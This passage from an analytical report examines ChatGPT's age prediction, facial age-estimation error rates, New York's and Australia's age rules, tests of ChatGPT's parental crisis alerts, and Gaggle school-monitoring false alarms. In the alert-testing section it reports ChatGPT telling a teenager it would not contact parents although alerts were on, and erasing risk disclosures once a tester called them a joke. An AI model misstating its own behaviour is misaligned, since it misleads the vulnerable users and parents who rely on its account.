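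The laboratory and New York's rules both use "false positive" for a missed minor (a minor whom a check treats as an adult). This report uses the term for the opposite error, an adult whom a check treats as a minor.

### How ChatGPT's age prediction works

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in January 2026. Users who say they are under 18 automatically get the teen version of ChatGPT. For everyone else, the software predicts age from account data and behavior, including how usage changes over time. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, it may also consider the general topics a user talks about. Its prediction can override a date of birth that makes the user an adult.

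The teen version limits violent and sexual content, depictions of self-harm, dangerous viral challenges, and content that promotes extreme dieting. It shows no ads. OpenAI applies these protections by default when the software has too little information about a user or its age estimate is uncertain. An adult may therefore get the teen version because their account is new and has little history. OpenAI evidently considers missing a minor worse than restricting an adult, but it hasn't said how likely it must be that a user is a minor before the software switches the account.

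The software also repeats its predictions, so an account can move to the teen version after months in the adult one. Each new prediction can catch a minor the software missed earlier, but it can also misclassify an adult. OpenAI stops running predictions on an account once the user proves they are an adult.

Persona, the company that checks the selfie or identity document, deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. In some countries, Persona may ask for both a selfie and a document, and it checks that the selfie matches the photo on the document. An adult can appeal at any time if a new prediction causes them to be treated as a minor. In other situations, the option to appeal depends on the account, and a bug in the mobile apps has shown the option to people who can't use it.

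### The 12 percent figure

In March 2026, The Decoder summarized a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system had classified roughly 12 percent of minors as adults. At that rate, the system would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million minors who use ChatGPT each week. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes the figure as the error rate "at one point," so it may have changed since. OpenAI's announcement and its help page give no error rate for minors or adults.

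Adults have been treated as minors too. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some were stuck in the teen version and worried that proving their age would invade their privacy. Complaints can't show how common the problem is, because even a fairly accurate system would produce many of them on a service this large.

How much the 12 percent matters depends on what the adult version contains. The Journal reported on OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" with erotic conversations. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and the company has postponed it indefinitely. When a company adds riskier material to its adult version, each minor it mistakes for an adult is exposed to more harm, so it should lower the threshold for treating users as minors even if the age check hasn't changed.

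### Buffer ages

A selfie can settle an appeal only if software can judge age from a face. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tests how well software does this. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, which NIST updates as developers submit new software. By August 2025, the results covered 33 algorithms, tested on about 11 million photos of people whose ages were known.

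Age estimates are noisy even for one person. An artist photographed himself every day for years in much the same pose, and the algorithms' estimates varied by several years. Talking, smiling and frowning all shifted the estimate in a one-minute video of another man.

Platforms can allow for the noise in age estimates by using a buffer age, much as a shop assistant might ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25. With a buffer age of 25, the platform accepts a user as an adult if the software estimates that they are 25 or older. A lower estimate is inconclusive, so the user is classed as neither an adult nor a minor and has to prove their age another way. The platform or the law has to decide how to treat users who don't.

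A higher buffer misses fewer minors but delays more adults, as the table shows for two of the algorithms. The figures for minors cover ages 13 to 17, with less weight on the younger ages, and the figures for adults weight every age from 18 to 71 equally.

| Buffer age | Regula: minors missed | Regula: adults delayed | Viante: minors missed | Viante: adults delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% | 37.0% | 0.6% |
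| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 12.8% | 3.6% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 2.5% | 10.5% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% | 0.3% | 18.8% |

At a buffer of 25, Viante misses about 40 times as many minors as Regula, though it looks more convenient for adults. A fairer comparison sets each buffer so that both algorithms miss 0.3 percent of minors. Regula then delays 12.6 percent of adults, and Viante delays 18.8 percent.

Most of Regula's delays come from the buffer rather than from mistakes. Even a perfect estimator would delay all adults under 25, who make up 13 percent of adults (seven of the 54 ages from 18 to 71). A platform popular with students would delay a much larger share of its users.

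NIST has since tested newer software, and in May 2026 the lowest rate of missed minors at a buffer of 25 was 1.7 percent, plus or minus 1 point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That is higher than Regula's 0.3 percent in the table, presumably because NIST calculated the two figures differently, so it isn't evidence that the software got worse.

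### New York's limits

New York has set a legal limit on how many minors platforms may fail to identify. The state's attorney general released final rules for the SAFE for Kids Act on July 28, 2026, and they take effect on January 25, 2027. The rules apply to social media platforms whose users spend at least 20 percent of their time on personalized feeds of other users' posts. According to *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ZwillGen, a platform may show such a feed only to users it has established are adults and to minors whose parents consent. Other minors can still see the platform's content without the personalized feed.

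Platforms can choose to estimate a user's age from a face or voice, infer it from information such as account activity or an email address, or verify it with official identification. An accredited outside tester must certify each method every year, and a method can pass only if it keeps missed minors within limits that depend on age. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* quotes these limits. The table below lists them with an example of an invented platform that checks 100,000 minors.

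| Age | Most that may pass as adults | Minors checked | Most missed minors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 8 to 13 | 1% | 19,000 | 190 |
| 14 to 15 | 2% | 30,000 | 600 |
| 16 | 8% | 22,000 | 1,760 |
| 17 | 15% | 28,000 | 4,200 |
| All minors | 6.8% | 100,000 | 6,751 |

The 17-year-olds are 28 percent of the minors but account for 62 percent of the permitted misses. Suppose another platform attracts younger children, with 5,000 aged 0 to 7, 50,000 aged 8 to 13, 25,000 aged 14 to 15, and 10,000 each aged 16 and 17. The same limits would allow it only 3,305 misses. An overall error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also gives the ages of the minors. ChatGPT's age check was not built for these rules, but they can be used to judge the 12 percent figure. A method with that overall rate could meet every limit only if at least 57 percent of the minors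 were 17.

### Why the limits loosen near 18

Older teenagers are harder to tell from adults. With a buffer age of 25, Yoti's newest algorithm in the 2025 results missed 1.0 percent of 14-year-olds and 6.7 percent of 17-year-olds. A miss matters less at 17, because the user will be entitled to the personalized feed within a year.

A regulator who thought it as bad to miss a 17-year-old as a 12-year-old would still set a looser limit for 17-year-olds, because catching one more of them means inconveniencing many more adults. So New York's limits don't mean that it considers a miss at age 12 to be 15 times as bad as one at 17.

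A platform also can't apply a lower buffer to 17-year-olds alone, because it doesn't know who they are. It has to choose one buffer that satisfies the limit for every age, so the limit that is hardest for its software to meet determines the buffer. In Hanaoka and colleagues' results with a buffer of 25, 14 of the 33 algorithms stayed within New York's limits at each age from 14 to 17. The other 19 missed more than 2 percent of 15-year-olds, though several were comfortably within the limit for 17-year-olds. On this evidence, the generous limit at 17 may have little effect on platforms that use facial estimation, because the limit for 14- and 15-year-olds already requires a fairly good algorithm or a high buffer.

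A flat limit of 2 percent would have been much harder to meet. Only one of the 33 algorithms missed fewer than 2 percent of 17-year-olds at a buffer of 25, while 16 did so at a buffer of 28.

Suppose the platform in the table also has 900,000 adult users, spread evenly between ages 18 and 71, and uses Regula's algorithm. Raising the buffer from 25 to 28 would catch about 770 more minors aged 14 to 17. It would also make about 57,600 more adults prove their age another way, or 75 for each extra minor. That is worthwhile only if missing a minor is at least 75 times as bad as asking an adult for further proof. New York doesn't require the platform to raise the buffer, because the algorithm already meets the state's limits for these ages at 25.

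### The error that New York doesn't limit

The rules set no maximum for adults wrongly treated as minors. *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, argues that this encourages platforms to choose methods that shut out adults. A method that never accepted anyone as an adult would meet every limit on minors wrongly treated as adults.

There is a good case for the asymmetry. An adult who loses the personalized feed will probably notice and is guaranteed an appeal under the rules, whereas a minor mistaken for an adult won't appeal, so that mistake may go unnoticed. Platforms already have a commercial reason to avoid annoying adults, so the state can concentrate on minors who are missed. The harm to adults is also modest, since they can still read posts from accounts they follow.

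But an appeal helps only people willing to make one. Some of ChatGPT's adult users already prefer the teen version to sending a selfie. KGI also doubts that commercial pressure will protect adults reliably, because offering several methods costs money and the rules don't generally require it. KGI wants limits on both kinds of error.

The objection is stronger when adults lose something they need. Limiting only missed minors is defensible for a social media feed but would be a poor model for a service where adults look for medical information. Even a loose limit on wrongly restricted adults would rule out the worst methods. Testers already have to measure this error when they certify a method, so a limit would need little extra testing. But the certification reports don't have to be public, so outsiders may not be able to tell how many adults each method turns away.

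NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, goes further and calls such laws unconstitutional in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*. Better error limits wouldn't resolve this constitutional objection.

### When users get a second chance

KGI's other main criticism is that New York sets standards for individual methods but not for the whole sequence a user goes through. Suppose a platform offers two methods with independent errors, each of which passes 15 percent of 17-year-olds as adults and rejects 20 percent of adults. The overall error rates then depend on how the platform combines the methods.

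| | One method | Pass either of two | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17-year-olds treated as adults | 15% | 28% | 2% |
| Adults treated as minors | 20% | 4% | 36% |

Each method alone is within New York's limit, but a platform that accepts a pass from either one would miss between 15 and 28 percent of 17-year-olds. The share depends on how much the two methods' errors overlap, and they would overlap somewhat, since a teenager who looks old may also behave like an adult online. Allowing appeals also increases the share of minors missed. If ChatGPT's software flags 88 percent of minors, and all of them appeal with a selfie that fools the check 5 percent of the time, the share missed rises from 12 to about 16 percent.

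Letting users repeat an age check can raise the chance that a minor passes. Australia's online safety regulator found a platform that had allowed users an average of 24 attempts a day at its facial check, according to FBC News. The platform has since reversed the practice. If a 14-year-old had a 2 percent chance of passing each time, and the attempts were independent, 24 attempts would give a 38 percent chance of passing at least once. The attempts aren't independent, because the face is the same, but a frown or different lighting can change the estimate. A certified error rate for a single attempt therefore needs to be paired with a limit on attempts.

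New York excludes inconclusive results when it calculates a method's rate of missed minors, so the official rate can understate how many minors a platform treats as adults. A platform may presume that a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it doesn't otherwise know that the user is a minor. Suppose a platform's only method is inconclusive for 400 of 1,000 users aged 17 and passes 60 of the other 600 as adults. The official rate is 10 percent, which is within the limit. If the platform presumes that the 400 are adults, it treats 460 of the 1,000, or 46 percent, as adults.

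The presumption protects adults who have no identity document and whose faces are hard to judge. ChatGPT instead restricts users when their age is uncertain, which protects minors but also restricts those adults. Either policy can be reasonable, but a system's error rates should include the people its policy affects. Testers in New York must at least record how often each method is inconclusive.

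The rules also require that a method detect 98 percent of attempts to cheat it. KGI points out that the measured rate depends on which tricks the tester tries. A method could detect every printed photograph held up to a camera and still miss a borrowed phone or an older sibling's face.

### Faces, documents and behavior compared

The main ways of checking age have different weaknesses, and the evidence about them is uneven.

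| | Facial estimation | Identity document | Behavioral prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Independent tests; weakest near 18 | Highly accurate if genuine and the user's own | About 12% of minors missed in ChatGPT at one point |
| Who is likely to be misjudged | Varies by sex, region of birth and photo quality | Adults without a document can't pass | No published breakdown for ChatGPT |
| What the user gives up | An image of their face | A name, birth date and photo | Analysis of activity and conversation topics |

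NIST's *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) reports large demographic differences. In April 2025, the average error was 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe and 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. Average error doesn't show how many minors a check will miss, because only overestimates let minors pass. At a buffer of 25, one of Innovatrics' algorithms missed about 17 percent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, 2 percent of boys born there, and almost no boys born in Eastern Europe. Its average across all the groups was 4.8 percent, well within New York's limit for that age. An age check can therefore meet a limit on average while protecting some girls much less than boys. The tendency to overestimate these girls' ages probably also makes the check easier for adult women from East Africa to pass.

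According to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*, the gaps are narrowing in newer software, but quality still varies between vendors: for 13- to 16-year-olds, the best average error was about 2 years and the tenth-best vendor's was 3.86 years. Most algorithms did worse on webcam photos taken at border crossings, where travelers often weren't facing the camera, than on photos taken in an office. NIST didn't test disguises or makeup, which a determined teenager might use.

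Predicting age from behavior avoids errors caused by badly lit photos, but it may confuse adults with teenagers who use a service in similar ways. A teacher who plans lessons with ChatGPT every evening could look like a student doing homework. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how often this happens without published error rates by age and group.

Which method best protects privacy depends on what a user objects to. Software can estimate age from a face and then delete the image, without identifying the person. A document reveals more, and New York requires platforms that request official identification to offer an alternative. Platforms must delete data collected for the check, or strip it of identifying details, immediately after use, according to Net Influencer. Behavioral prediction requires nothing from most users, but it analyzes how all of them use the service. A platform might sensibly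 start with behavior, request a selfie only in doubtful cases, and request documents only as a last resort. Most adults would then have to submit neither, although each added step gives minors another way to go undetected unless the platform tests the steps together.

### What happened in Australia

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. The number of children affected was smaller, because many had several accounts and some accounts were no longer in use.

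Surveys give a better idea of how many children the platforms missed. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4 percent just before the rule to 42.1 percent about three months after it. Most children who had accounts before the rule therefore still had one.

Of the children who still had accounts, 50.2 percent said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1 percent said they had listed their age as 16 or older, and 18.2 percent said the platform had estimated their age incorrectly. Mistaken estimates were therefore not the main reason children still had accounts. These answers are self-reported, and some children may not know how a platform's software had classified them. But parents gave a similar explanation in a separate survey, where 66.8 percent of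 those whose child still had an account said the platform hadn't asked.

More accurate software would do little to reduce the share of underage users a platform misses if many of them are never checked. If a platform checks only half of its underage users and misses 2 percent of those it checks, it misses 51 percent overall. Halving the software's error rate would reduce this to 50.5 percent.

Some platforms also prompted children who had already given an age under 16 to attempt an age check, according to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. A few of those users may have understated their age, but for the rest, the check could change the result only by wrongly classifying them as 16 or older.

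New York's rules avoid part of Australia's problem, which was that children whom platforms never checked usually kept their accounts. In New York, a platform has to establish that a user is an adult before it shows the personalized feed, so a user it never checks should get the version for minors.

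## Alerting parents and schools when a child may be in danger

OpenAI has a system that sends alerts when a teenager may be in danger, separate from the one that puts teenagers in the right version of ChatGPT. It introduced the alerts in September 2025 and extended them to eating disorders a year later. Outside testers found that the system seldom sent an alert when it should have. Monitoring software in American schools has drawn complaints that it sends alerts when it shouldn't.

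### How an alert reaches a parent

If a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT that she wants to die, a parent can get an alert only if the two have already linked their accounts. Either can send the invitation, but the other has to accept it, and a teenager can link to only one parent, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Alerts are on by default but may take a few hours to start working after the accounts are linked.

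Once software has flagged the message, a reviewer decides whether to send the parent the brief notice described earlier. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said that full-time employees do all the reviewing, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. She also said the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the message. Reviewers also look for signs of disordered eating in ordinary chats, but not in ChatGPT's Work and Codex tools.

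It is less clear whether OpenAI would contact emergency services. When it launched parental controls, the company was still deciding when to do so, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). The current help page tells parents to call emergency services themselves and doesn't mention OpenAI doing so.

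OpenAI says little about what triggers an alert. When Engadget asked which conversations about eating disorders would trigger one, the company said only that any sign of possible "serious self-harm" could. It has acknowledged that some alerts will be false and considers that better than staying silent, but this position is consistent with almost any view of how much worse a missed alert is than a false one. It hasn't published how often alerts are wrong or how often the system fails to send one when it should. In August 2026, Torney and Radesky asked for the rate of missed alerts in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. They also asked how long alerts take and how many families have linked accounts.

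The share of teenagers with a linked parent matters as much as the share of emergencies the system catches. If one teenager in ten had a linked parent and the system caught half of all emergencies, parents would hear about one emergency in twenty. Josh Golin, who runs the child safety group Fairplay, told Engadget that the overwhelming majority of parents don't use such tools.

### Testing the alerts with invented teenagers

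The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August 2026. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, the institute ran the same prompts again, more than 4,000 in all. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (Torney and Radesky, 2026), rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

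To find out what triggers an alert, testers created more than a dozen free accounts and linked each to a parent's account before chatting. They played four invented teenagers: one suicidal, one who cut herself, and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and all contained explicit statements about the danger, but no parent account received an alert.

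The institute did receive four alerts on two other accounts, which testers had used for weeks to send hundreds of prompts about mental health. Before the launch, one alert arrived three hours after the first crisis message and another after three days. The two alerts after the launch came within an hour of testing on the topic. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a single conversation is.

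*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. The institute found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its conclusion. Half of the invented teenagers also had eating disorders. Alerts for eating disorders went live only on September 10, so any earlier conversations about them couldn't have triggered one.

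These objections weaken the finding but don't refute it. If the system caught more than about 21 percent of such conversations, it would miss all 13 less than one time in 20. If only six of the conversations were a fair test, the system could catch up to about 40 percent and still plausibly miss all six. Either rate would be poor for conversations this explicit.

The claim about account history is weaker. On the two older accounts, testers sent 792 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource, and got four alerts. At that rate, if 13 new accounts had each sent 20 such messages, they would have triggered 1.3 alerts on average, and none at all about a quarter of the time. The older accounts may have triggered alerts only because testers sent them so many messages. Also, the alerts that the institute shows from after the launch came from a paid account, while the new accounts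 were free. For a parent, though, it makes little difference whether the system needs a long history or just many messages.

### Missed referrals and missed minors

The institute also tested ChatGPT's replies to the teenager. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to those 201 prompts.

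| Share of responses that | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed 26 percent of warranted referrals. A response that told the teenager to talk to a trusted adult but gave no resource counted as a miss. Since 94 percent of responses gave that advice and 74 percent gave a resource, at least 20 percent gave the advice without a resource. Most of the misses therefore still directed the teenager to a trusted adult.

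The overall rate of missed referrals barely changed with the launch, and chance could explain the difference. Hotline referrals fell more, though not for every topic. The share dropped from 63 to 3 percent for depression and from 88 to 77 percent for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4 to 58 percent for substance use. The institute cautions that the teen settings may not be the cause, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing.

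OpenAI answered that its own, larger data show more hotline information appearing for users under 18 over the same period. Both findings can be true. Hotline information can appear more times because more teenagers use ChatGPT, or because ChatGPT shows it more often to teenagers who don't need it, and neither would mean that ChatGPT misses fewer crises.

A teenager whom ChatGPT treats as an adult has no parental alerts. Testers posing as young adolescents sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They mentioned locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the age, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. According to Fried, OpenAI says that age prediction deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some added protections in the meantime. The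 test was too short to rule out a later switch, but it shows that a child who registers as an adult can remain in the adult version for a week despite telling the chatbot their real age.

Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, the company it tested, and from other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It also announced that it had joined OpenAI in backing a California measure that would require AI companies to alert parents to signs of self-harm. The institute says it has full editorial independence. Money from OpenAI would be more likely to soften the verdict than to harden it, and the verdict was harsh. But a group that campaigns for parental alerts also has reasons to publicize their failures.

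### What a scripted crisis can't measure

Every conversation in the alert test was written to deserve an alert, so a system that alerted parents about every conversation would have gotten a perfect score. The test therefore offers some evidence of sensitivity, but it doesn't measure how many parents would get a frightening message because their child was writing a short story.

In the referral test, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of the 30 prompts about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, although the psychiatrists judged that none of them warranted one. A needless phone number does far less harm than a needless alert, and different parts of the system may produce the two, so this false-positive rate can't be used to estimate how many alerts are false.

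The institute compares ChatGPT unfavorably with mental health apps made for teenagers, where an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. The comparison is fair on speed, but a teenager who opens a mental health app is much more likely to be in distress than one who opens ChatGPT for homework. At the same threshold, a much larger share of ChatGPT's alerts would therefore be false.

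A better test would mix the scripted crises with ordinary conversations that sound alarming, such as song lyrics, an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, or a question about a friend. Testers could count the alerts in both groups. They would need a very large number of ordinary conversations, because even a rate of one in 10,000 would produce many false alerts on a service this size. OpenAI could do this far more easily than outsiders, because it can follow up on the real alerts it sends.

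### Schools with too many alerts

Schools have more experience with false alarms. Around 1,500 US school districts use software from the company Gaggle to scan what students write, draw and upload on school accounts. In a process similar to OpenAI's, the software flags an item, Gaggle's staff review it, and the company then sends the school an alert, or calls if the danger looks imminent. In the 2024–25 school year, the software scanned nearly 6.9 billion items and staff reviewed 8.7 million of them, according to Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025). Staff forwarded 482,203 of these to schools and dismissed the other 94 percent or so.

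Many false alarms still get through. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, received more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, according to an Associated Press analysis of district records (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). More than 200 came from homework. The software flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health." Administrators called in members of a photography class over suspected nudity in their pictures, and the students had to use their own backups to prove there was none because the software had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts.

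A precision of a little over one-third means about two false alarms for each real concern. Most people would accept that if a false alarm led only to a short talk with a counselor. A counselor in Vancouver, Washington, welcomed minor alerts as a chance to meet students, according to Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a reprint of an investigation by the Associated Press and The Seattle Times. But staff need time for those talks. Soon after Lawrence introduced Gaggle, the superintendent acknowledged that poor training had left staff overwhelmed by alerts, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has 'inundated' district*.

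False alarms do much more harm when the police respond. In Tennessee, classmates teased a 13-year-old about her tanned skin and called her Mexican. She replied with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday, which set off Gaggle's software. Police arrested her that morning. She spent the night in jail, and her parents allege in a lawsuit that officers strip-searched her. State law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school hadn't used the product as intended and should have treated the joke as "a teachable moment." But a company that sells alerts can't control what a school does with them. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that a study by the research organization RAND found that districts decide for themselves how to respond, and that schools short of mental health staff often turn to the police.

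In Polk County, Florida, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations under a state law called the Baker Act, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those examinations may have saved a life, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic. An examination doesn't confirm that the student was in danger, so an evaluator can't count all 72 as successes.

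The Associated Press examined records of Gaggle's alerts, which include false alarms but not the cases Gaggle missed. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on crises it had written itself, so it could find missed crises but not false alarms. Gaggle may also overlook many students in danger, and ChatGPT may also alarm many parents needlessly. This evidence therefore can't show which system has the better threshold for sending alerts, or even that their thresholds differ.

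### Which students the software exposes

In one year, alerts flagged about 10 percent of students in Vancouver's school district and about a quarter of those at its arts school. Arts students may be more distressed, but they also write more fiction, and one had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene.

Gay and transgender students face a particular risk because an alert about their mood may also reveal their sexuality or gender identity. According to Newsday, the district accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 student documents, which showed that at least six students had potentially been outed to school officials after writing about their sexuality or gender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate reported that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to their family. The school board ended its trial of Gaggle, partly because it feared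 that students would stop trusting adults.

These cases show that the harm happens, but not how often. Survey evidence is also hard to interpret. In a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 7 percent of students reported that immigration authorities had contacted a student because of something a monitoring tool picked up, according to The Emancipator, but several of them may have had the same case in mind. To find out whether the software makes more mistakes about some groups, a district would have to compare false alarms across groups, as auditors have done for child welfare tools. The Lawrence school district had no record of such an audit when Budington requested one under Kansas's open records law (*Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*).

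### Can anyone check the lives saved?

Districts defend the software mainly by pointing to the students it has helped. Lawrence officials say it detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The school board renewed the contract 6–1 in July 2024, according to *School board renews AI surveillance software* (2024) in the high school's newspaper, LHS Budget. Gaggle reports 1,088 lives saved in the 2024–25 school year but doesn't explain how it decides that a life was saved.

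Some claims that alerts have saved students' lives are surely true. A student who writes a goodbye note at midnight and gets a visit an hour later may well be alive because of that visit. But counting the lives saved requires knowing what would have happened without the alerts. Many students who write about suicide don't attempt it, and in some cases a friend or parent already knew and was about to act.

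Gaggle's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. When Budington's request reached the company, it cited a survey in which users of student safety software estimated that it had prevented a median of one suicide for every 200 students over two years, or one for every 400 students in a year. At that rate, 1,088 lives would correspond to about 435,000 students, or 290 in each of Gaggle's 1,500 districts, yet Vancouver alone has about 22,000. A median can differ from an average, and the survey covered other products too, but the gap is so wide that at least one of the numbers is probably based on impressions rather than deaths prevented.

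No independent study has shown that the software lowers student suicide rates, according to Newsday, and in 2023 RAND found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. A single district has too few suicides to settle the question, but several districts could introduce the software in a random order and compare hospital visits for self-harm, much as Grimon and Mills did for a child welfare tool in Colorado. The districts would have to be willing to share their records. When students asked the Lawrence school district for records about its later switch to another company's product, the district produced none. A judge found that it had broken the open records law, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*.

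### When the parent is the danger

One of the institute's invented teenagers, a 14-year-old called Amara, lived with an abusive father. Her script included a warning that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. OpenAI didn't alert him, and the institute counted this as a failure. If Amara were real, an alert to her father could have put her life at risk. There is no sign that reviewers withheld the alert to protect her, since the other three teenagers' parents weren't alerted either. But a test that scores only whether an alert goes out would penalize a reviewer who rightly withheld one.

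OpenAI's help page describes no exception to parent alerts for a teenager who says a parent is violent. Since each teenager can link to only one parent, the company can't alert a safer one instead. A teenager afraid of a parent can refuse the invitation or unlink later, but unlinking notifies the parent, and a controlling parent may have insisted on the link.

Keeping the conversation private helps somewhat. A parent who learns only that the concern is self-harm doesn't learn that the conversation began with a question about coming out, as a school official looking at one of Gaggle's screenshots would. But the parent will naturally ask what is wrong, and the teenager has to answer at a moment they didn't choose. Teenagers also need to know in advance that their parents might be alerted. In one of the institute's tests, ChatGPT's reply stated that it wouldn't contact parents, although the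 account was linked and notifications were on.

For most teenagers, a parent is still the best person to tell. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget that one of the most effective treatments for eating disorders in adolescents depends on the family, though she acknowledged that some parents are part of the problem. Golin suggested trying alerts on a small group first to see whether the teenagers end up better off. Whoever ran the trial would also have to ask the teenagers privately what happened at home afterward, because a parent who punished a child for an alert would be unlikely to report it.

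### Steps short of alerting a parent

A response milder than alerting a parent can usually have a lower cutoff, but how much lower depends on its benefits as well as its drawbacks.

The mildest response is a better reply in the chat itself, such as asking whether the teenager is safe right now. The reply arrives at once, while even a punctual alert may take an hour, and a needless question takes only a few seconds. ChatGPT could therefore ask at the first hint of danger, but it has become less likely to ask. Before the launch, virtually all of its replies to the prompts that warranted a crisis resource contained a question, compared with only 13 percent afterward. The institute's reviewers still judged much of the advice clinically sound, though giving advice doesn't establish whether someone has already taken pills.

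Showing a crisis line number also does little harm, so a very low threshold makes sense the first time. The harm grows with repetition. If each needless display made a teenager 2 percent less likely to read the next one, after 27 of them the chance of reading one that mattered would fall to 58 percent. A company can deal with this by limiting how often it shows the number for mild signs, while always showing it for explicit ones. A crisis line especially suits a teenager like Amara because it doesn't involve her father.

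Asking the teenager before telling anyone else takes longer, but it can improve the decision. Suppose 1,000 teenagers send messages that suggest a 10 percent chance of danger, and 100 of them are really at risk. ChatGPT asks each of them about their safety and plans, and 60 of the 100 at risk and 90 of the other 900 give a worrying answer. The chance of danger is then 40 percent among the 150 who gave a worrying answer and 4.7 percent among the rest. If missing a teenager in danger is 20 times as bad as a false alert, the cutoff for alerting parents is 4.8 percent, so the company would alert 150 families instead of 1,000. It would avoid 810 false alerts and miss 40 teenagers at risk, which is very slightly better than alerting everyone.

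Asking a teenager about the danger before alerting an adult has only a narrow advantage over alerting immediately, because some teenagers in danger will deny it. In one of the institute's tests, a tester described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then wrote that it had all been a joke. ChatGPT removed the disclosures from its memory, although it still recommended talking to an adult. A denial should lower the estimated risk somewhat, but the earlier disclosures should still count. Asking first is therefore best when the signs are ambiguous and there is time to wait. It can also reveal which adult would be safe to tell. It would be a mistake to delay an alert for a teenager who describes a suicide attempt already under way, unless the alert would go to someone dangerous.

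OpenAI lets adults name a trusted contact for the company to notify if it detects a serious risk of suicide, but teenagers can't use this feature. Letting them name an adult other than a parent, such as an aunt, a coach or a school counselor, would give reviewers someone to contact when a parent is the problem. The company would need to check that the contact was a suitable adult and not, say, an abusive older boyfriend.

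A needless call to a school counselor may do less harm than one to parents, but that doesn't always justify a lower threshold for calling the counselor. In an earlier example, a needless call to parents did 3 units of harm and a justified one prevented 60, a ratio of 20. Suppose a needless call to a counselor does only 1 unit of harm. If a justified call prevents 30, the ratio is 30 and the threshold falls to 3.2 percent. But a counselor can't sit with a teenager overnight or lock up the medicine at home, so the call may prevent less harm. If it prevents only 15 units, the ratio is 15 and the threshold rises to 6.3 percent, higher than for parents.

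The benefit of an alert also depends on whether the teenager trusts the adult who receives it. Many students feel they have no adult at school to turn to when they are upset, and surveillance may make this worse, according to Brookings' *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns*. Barbara Tholen, who advises Lawrence High School's student journalists, told the school board that administrators were "no longer trusted adults but are perceived as spies." Alerting a contact the teenager chose in advance avoids part of that problem. A system can reasonably alert that contact to weaker signs of danger than it would report to a school official the student never agreed to involve.

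## Reporting suspected sexual exploitation to the authorities

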